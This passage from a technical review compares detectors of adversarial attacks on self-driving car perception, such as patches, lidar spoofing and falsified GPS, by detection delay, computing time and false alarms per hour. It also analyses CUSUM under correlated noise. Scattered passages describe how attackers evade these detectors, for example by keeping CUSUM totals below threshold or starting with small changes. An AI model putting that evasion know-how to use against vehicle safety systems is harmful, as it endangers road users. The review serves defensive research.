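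Cai and Koutsoukos also built a simpler version. Its network maps normal images close to a single point, and an image's score is its distance from that point. This gives only one p-value per frame, so the martingale combines the p-values from the last *N* frames. The detector raises an alarm when ln *M* crosses a threshold, without using CUSUM.

Both versions detected the heavy rain in all 92 runs. With settings that caused no false alarms in the 108 normal runs, the reconstruction version took 18 to 20 frames on average, or 0.9 to 1.0 s. The distance version took 17.8 frames with a 10-frame window and 13.3 frames (0.66 s) with a 20-frame window. The longer window may have been faster because the rain was already getting heavier before it passed the limit of 20, when the delay count began.

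These delays don't transfer directly to an attack. The rain got heavier by only 2 to 9 points in 18 frames, while a patch or a laser can change the image at once, so a strong attack might take fewer frames to detect. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the thresholds by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, apparently on the same runs. They stopped each simulation at the alarm, so the test can't show whether the car would still have had time to brake.

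The false alarm results are weaker than they look because the 108 normal runs, at about 7 s each, total only about 13 minutes of driving. The worst result for either version was two false alarms in that time, or about ten an hour. Even a detector with none could have a true rate of up to 14 an hour, by the usual rule that zero events in a period *T* are compatible with a rate of up to 3/*T* at 95% confidence.

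A second test covered a real kind of attack, in which black lines are painted on the road to mislead a network that steers directly from camera images. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 drives with painted lines, 69 of which ended in a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos report neither the detection delay nor a false alarm rate for this test.

### Waiting time and computing time

A detector that needs *n* frames from a camera running at *f* frames per second, and *c* seconds to process each one, raises its alarm after about

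$$\frac{n}{f} + c$$

seconds, provided it finishes each frame before the next arrives. In most designs the first term is far larger. The condition can fail, though. With 20 reconstructions per frame, the detector of Cai and Koutsoukos took 75 ms, and a new image arrived every 50 ms. The distance version took about 2 ms.

PercepGuard, presented by Man, Muller and colleagues in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, shows how easily the first term is overlooked. It detects misclassification attacks, such as a patch that makes the perception software label a car as a person. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, predicts what an object is using only how its box moves and changes shape. For example, an object that stays in the middle of the lane at 60 km/h is probably a car, even if it is labeled a person. PercepGuard raises an alarm when the prediction differs from the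 label.

The network's accuracy on normal driving levelled off after four or five frames, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 s at 30 frames per second. But both of their datasets have five frames per second, so the five frames covered a full second. At 30 frames per second, an object moves only a sixth as far between frames, so five frames would show much less of the motion that the network learned to recognise. Until someone tests the network at the higher rate, one second is the safer figure. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels 14 m in one second, compared with 2.3 m in 0.17 s.

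*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares PercepGuard with its own detector in a simulator running at 10 frames per second. It describes PercepGuard's detection time as 128 to 160 ms, which is four or five frames at 32 ms of computing each. But five frames take half a second to arrive at the simulator's frame rate, and the paper's results give PercepGuard's average latency as 6.73 s.

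VisionGuard monitors the car's own motion and ignores the camera images. Its premise is that a printed patch never works equally well from every distance and angle, so a car approaching one brakes and accelerates erratically. The detector forecasts the car's position and speed from recent GPS and motion-sensor readings. If two forecasts are both wrong by more than a set amount, it enters a warning state for up to 50 steps and adds up the errors. If the sum passes a threshold, it raises the alarm.

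In the simulator, VisionGuard detected all the attacks with a latency of 5.0 to 6.5 s and needed 3.1 ms of computing per frame. The latency seems to be measured from the start of the drive, when the sign was still far away, since an alarm at frame 65 corresponds to 6.5 s. The time from warning to alarm, 5 to 30 frames (0.5 to 3 s), is a better measure of how long detection takes. A vehicle could begin to slow gently at the warning, but an ordinary stop sign also triggers the warning.

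On a closed road, a small driverless vehicle started 10 m from a doctored stop sign at 18 km/h. The alarm came at frame 40, or after 1.3 s at the camera's 30 frames per second. If the vehicle held its speed, it had covered 6.7 m by then and had 3.3 m left. With 0.3 s of latency and braking at 7 m/s², it needed almost exactly that distance to stop. A detector that relies on odd vehicle behavior will always have this problem, because part of the harm must happen before the detector can find anything.

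### Alarms within a frame or two

Some detectors are much faster because the attack immediately contradicts a prediction. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) tested a detector called 3D-TC2 against fake objects that a laser injects into lidar data. A network uses the 20 previous sweeps to predict what should occupy each patch of ground in the current sweep. If the object detector reports a car where the network predicted mostly empty background, 3D-TC2 marks the car as a possible fake.

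The 20 sweeps cover about a second, but the detector has them before the attack starts, so it can reach a decision at the first attacked sweep. It caught over 98% of fake cars this way but did worse with small objects, catching 47 to 57% of fake pedestrians. You et al. report a computing time of 24 ms with the faster of the two object detectors they tried.

You et al. tested only fakes that appeared in a single sweep. If a fake lasts, it enters the history the network uses to make predictions, and after a second it fills that history. The detector may therefore have only a few chances to detect a fake car before the network starts predicting it. You et al. also expect the detector to miss an object that has been hidden from the start, such as an adversarial object lying in the road as the car approaches.

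*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) used the equations of motion of drones and cars to predict each sensor reading, and CUSUM to add up the prediction errors. In one test, a model car was using its camera to follow a line on the floor when an attacker replaced the camera's images with a recorded one. The line seemed to jump sideways by half a metre, which no steering command could have caused, and the detector raised an alarm after 0.1 s. It took 0.2 s to detect falsified GPS readings on a drone.

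In a comparison on the drone, SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 2%. An older detector with a simpler motion model and a three-second window needed a false alarm rate of about 40% to detect as many. The comparison changes the motion model and the test together, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of CUSUM. These results are for sudden attacks, but Quinonez and colleagues also studied an attacker who keeps the CUSUM total just below the threshold. Such an attacker crashed a simulated drone that used the older detector, but could only push the drone with SAVIOR slightly off its altitude.

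### The delays side by side

The table converts the delays into distance at 50 km/h. The false alarm rates per hour are estimates from the size of each test, and "not reported" means the paper gives no rate that can be converted.

| Detector | Frames used | Frames per second | Delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Computing time per frame | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and Koutsoukos, reconstruction | no fixed window | 20 | 0.9–1.0 s | 12–14 m | 19–75 ms | 0–10, from 13 minutes |
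| Cai and Koutsoukos, distance | 5–20 | 20 | 0.6–1.0 s | 8–14 m | 2 ms | 0–10, from 13 minutes |
| Man and colleagues, PercepGuard | at least 5 | 5 | 1 s | 14 m | 32 ms | about 370 |
| You and colleagues, 3D-TC2 | 20 earlier sweeps | 20 | 1 sweep (0.05 s) | 0.7 m | 24 ms | not reported |
| Quinonez and colleagues, SAVIOR on a model car | no fixed window | not reported | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | not reported | not reported |
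| Han and colleagues, VisionGuard, simulator | up to 50 after a warning | 10 | 5.0–6.5 s from start of drive | 70–91 m | 3 ms | not reported |
| Han and colleagues, VisionGuard, road | up to 50 after a warning | 30 | 1.3 s from start of drive | 19 m | not reported | about 30, from 2 minutes |

The earlier worked cases allowed 1.6 s for a decision at 50 km/h and 0.6 s at 100 km/h. Most of the detection delays fit within 1.6 s, but only 3D-TC2 and SAVIOR are clearly fast enough for the 0.6 s limit, and they were tested on the most abrupt attacks.

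PercepGuard's rate of 370 false alarms an hour comes from the 5% false positive rate that Man and colleagues report per tracked object. Their driving dataset has about 130,000 objects in 1,600 clips of 40 s, or 7,300 objects an hour, so a 5% rate gives about one false alarm every ten seconds. The true figure could be quite different, because they measured the 5% on a small selection of objects and some tracks are too short to check. If a car checked only the objects that affect its driving, and those were one in 50, about seven false alarms an hour would remain. Man and colleagues recommend that an alarm inform the planner rather than make it ignore the object.

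The delay also depends on the attacker. In tests by Man and colleagues, PercepGuard caught over 99% of attackers who didn't know about it, but 86% of those who did and could use a large patch. Later attacks evaded it far more often. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, from 2024, shifts an object's boxes slightly without changing its label, and triggered PercepGuard in only 4 of 400 scenes. *FlyTrap* (2025), an attack on cameras that follow a moving target, includes a version designed to evade PercepGuard. With a ten-frame window, PercepGuard flagged that version 2.8% of the time, compared with 5% for harmless objects. The score gives no evidence of such an attack, and a longer window wouldn't help.

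Several other detectors check whether successive frames agree. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes real-time detection of falsified sensor data by comparing it across space and time. "Real-time" normally means that the computation keeps up with the sensors; it does not specify how many frames the detector must collect. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025) argue in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* that current work neglects the continuity between frames, and they keep the frames in sequence for recognising signs and traffic lights.

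### From errors per frame to alarms per hour

An error rate that sounds small can make a detector unusable. At 30 frames per second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal frames will flag 1,080 of them an hour.

The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to require several flagged frames in a row. If frames are independent, the probability that three given frames are all wrongly flagged is one in a million, which gives about 0.1 false alarms per hour. Requiring four in a row would reduce the rate to roughly one per 1,000 hours, with a delay of only 0.13 s.

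Suppose the overall rate is still 1%, but a wrongly flagged frame has an 80% chance of being followed by another, because whatever caused the error is still in view. The 1,080 flagged frames then form about 216 runs averaging five frames each. A run reaches three frames with probability 0.8² = 0.64, so the detector raises about 138 false alarms an hour, over a thousand times as many as it would if errors were independent.

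| Flagged frames required in a row | False alarms per hour, independent frames | False alarms per hour, 80% repeat chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,080 flagged frames | 216 runs |
| 3 | 0.1 | 138 |
| 10 | practically none | 29 |
| 56 | practically none | 0.001 |

To limit false alarms to one per 1,000 hours, the rule must require 56 flagged frames in a row, or 1.9 s. An attack seldom triggers the detector in every frame. If each attacked frame has a 90% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, it takes about four frames on average to get three flagged in a row, but about two minutes to get 56.

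The 80% figure is invented, but the problem does occur. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's normal runs, a speed limit sign raised the score for as long as it was in view, because the network couldn't reconstruct it accurately. Han and colleagues report a false alarm in heavy rain, which lasts much longer than a sign stays in view.

The only reliable way to find the rate of false alarms is to drive and count them. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, report over 99% detection accuracy on driving datasets and similar results in 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3. That is a long test for this field, but even with no false alarms, it could only show that the rate is below about one every three hours.

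### Counting runs or counting shares

A rule that requires an unbroken run of flagged frames discards good evidence after one missed frame. Man and colleagues tested two older detectors, NIC and SCEME, which check each frame separately. They combined the results for each object using either the longest run of flagged frames or the share of frames flagged. Using the share worked better for both detectors.

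If an attack has an independent 90% chance of triggering the detector in each frame, a rule that requires ten flagged frames out of ten is met only 35% of the time, while one that requires at least eight out of ten is met 93% of the time. The looser rule also raises more false alarms. With the 80% repeat chance, even counting only unbroken runs, runs of eight occur 45 times an hour, compared with 29 for runs of ten.

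The detector in *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) raises an alarm only if every frame looks suspicious for longer than the tracker would keep a lost object, on the grounds that a shorter attack has no effect. With a 60-frame deletion rule and the same 80% repeat chance, this would give less than one false alarm per 1,000 hours. But the alarm would come after two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m, and just after the tracker has dropped the real object. The rule also does not account for tracker hijacking, which needs only about three frames to leave a false track behind.

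### How correlated frames slow CUSUM down

CUSUM adds up a score from every frame instead of counting verdicts, but correlation affects it in the same way. As in the earlier examples, the score is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises its mean by *μ*. The noise is now first-order autoregressive, so each frame's noise is *ρ* times the previous frame's noise plus a new random part.

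The detector can remove the repeated part by subtracting *ρ* times the previous score from the current one. What remains is independent from frame to frame, with a variance of 1 − *ρ*². But most of the attack disappears in the subtraction as well, because the previous frame contained it too. The mean of the remainder is only (1 − *ρ*)*μ*. The evidence per frame is therefore

$$D_\rho = \frac{(1-\rho)^2\mu^2}{2(1-\rho^2)} = \frac{\mu^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

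With *ρ* = 0.8, each frame provides a ninth as much evidence as an independent frame would. For a shift of 1 and one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the average delay rises from 37 frames to about 333.

| Correlation between neighbouring frames, *ρ* | Delay in frames | Delay at 30 per second | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 1.2 s | 17 m |
| 0.5 | 111 | 3.7 s | 51 m |
| 0.8 | 333 | 11 s | 154 m |
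| 0.9 | 703 | 23 s | 325 m |

If a designer overlooks the correlation, the detector still responds in about 37 frames, but it raises a false alarm every few seconds, because runs of high scores that would be extremely unlikely in independent frames are common in correlated ones. Making false alarms rare again requires raising the threshold from 18.5 to about 166, which brings the delay back to 333 frames.

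Conformal martingales have the same difficulty, because their guarantee holds only if the order of the frames carries no information. Cai and Koutsoukos point out that with successive video frames, a martingale would keep growing even in normal driving. Their distance version therefore restarts the calculation in a short sliding window, where they treat the frames as interchangeable. The reconstruction version avoids the problem within a frame, since its *N* p-values come from random variations of one image, but its CUSUM still adds up scores from correlated frames.

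The formula describes an attack already under way. In the first attacked frame, the subtraction removes none of the shift, because the previous frame was normal. That frame supplies *μ*²/(2(1 − *ρ*²)) units on average. For *μ* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.8, this is 1.4 units, as much as the next 25 frames together. For *μ* = 3 and the same *ρ*, the first frame supplies 12.5 of the 18.5 units required, so a detector that looks for the jump needs about 13 frames in total instead of 37.

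Correlated noise makes a sudden change easier to detect and a steady one harder. Consistent with this, SAVIOR and 3D-TC2 caught abrupt attacks almost at once in experiments, while rain that worsened gradually took 12 frames or more on average to detect. An attacker can exploit this difference by starting with a small change. The change from a printed patch also starts small, because the patch grows slowly in the image as the car approaches.

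### Getting more evidence per second

Reducing the correlation in the score can shorten the delay more than any refinement of the test. If a better score lowers *ρ* from 0.8 to 0.5, the delay for a shift of 1 falls from 333 frames to 111. One way to reduce the correlation is to predict each reading well enough that only fresh noise remains, which requires a model that includes the lasting causes of error.

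Quinonez and colleagues' model of a drone left out wind, so in a simulated gust its predictions were wrong in the same way for as long as the wind blew, and CUSUM raised false alarms. When they added wind sensor readings to the model, the false alarms stopped. For a car, the model might similarly include road gradient, rain and low sun.

A second sensor helps most if the attack affects only one of the two. Suppose the errors in two cameras' scores have a correlation of 0.8, both between the cameras and from one frame to the next. If a patch in the road raises both scores by 1, adding the second camera only reduces the delay from 333 frames to 300. If a laser dazzles only one camera, the detector can use the other camera's score to estimate the shared errors and subtract them, which reduces the delay to about 120 frames. *AD$^2$* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for end-to-end driving systems,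 with a classifier that checks whether images from cameras with overlapping views are consistent with each other and with earlier frames from the same camera.

The second source can be speed data instead of a camera. PercepGuard caught 99% of attackers who knew about it when it also used the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, and 86% without them, although the two figures come from different datasets. When the attacker could also falsify the car's speed reading, the rate fell to 85%.

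Raising the frame rate does little to shorten the delay when frames are correlated. If frames were independent, doubling the rate from 30 to 60 frames per second would halve the 37-frame delay from 1.2 s to 0.6 s. But the correlation between two frames depends mainly on the time between them. If it is 0.8 for frames 33 ms apart, it is about 0.89 for frames 17 ms apart. At 60 frames per second, the detector then needs 664 frames instead of 333, and the delay is still 11 s. Lowering the rate from 30 to 10 frames per second adds less than half a second to the delay.

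With a voting rule, a higher frame rate can even increase false alarms. Three flagged frames in a row take 100 ms at 30 frames per second and 50 ms at 60, but at 60 the frames are more alike, and false alarms rise from 138 to about 180 an hour. A faster camera helps if much of the noise is new in every image, as electronic noise is in the dark. It also shows a sudden attack sooner, by up to 17 ms when the rate doubles from 30 to 60. A car at 50 km/h travels 23 cm in that time.
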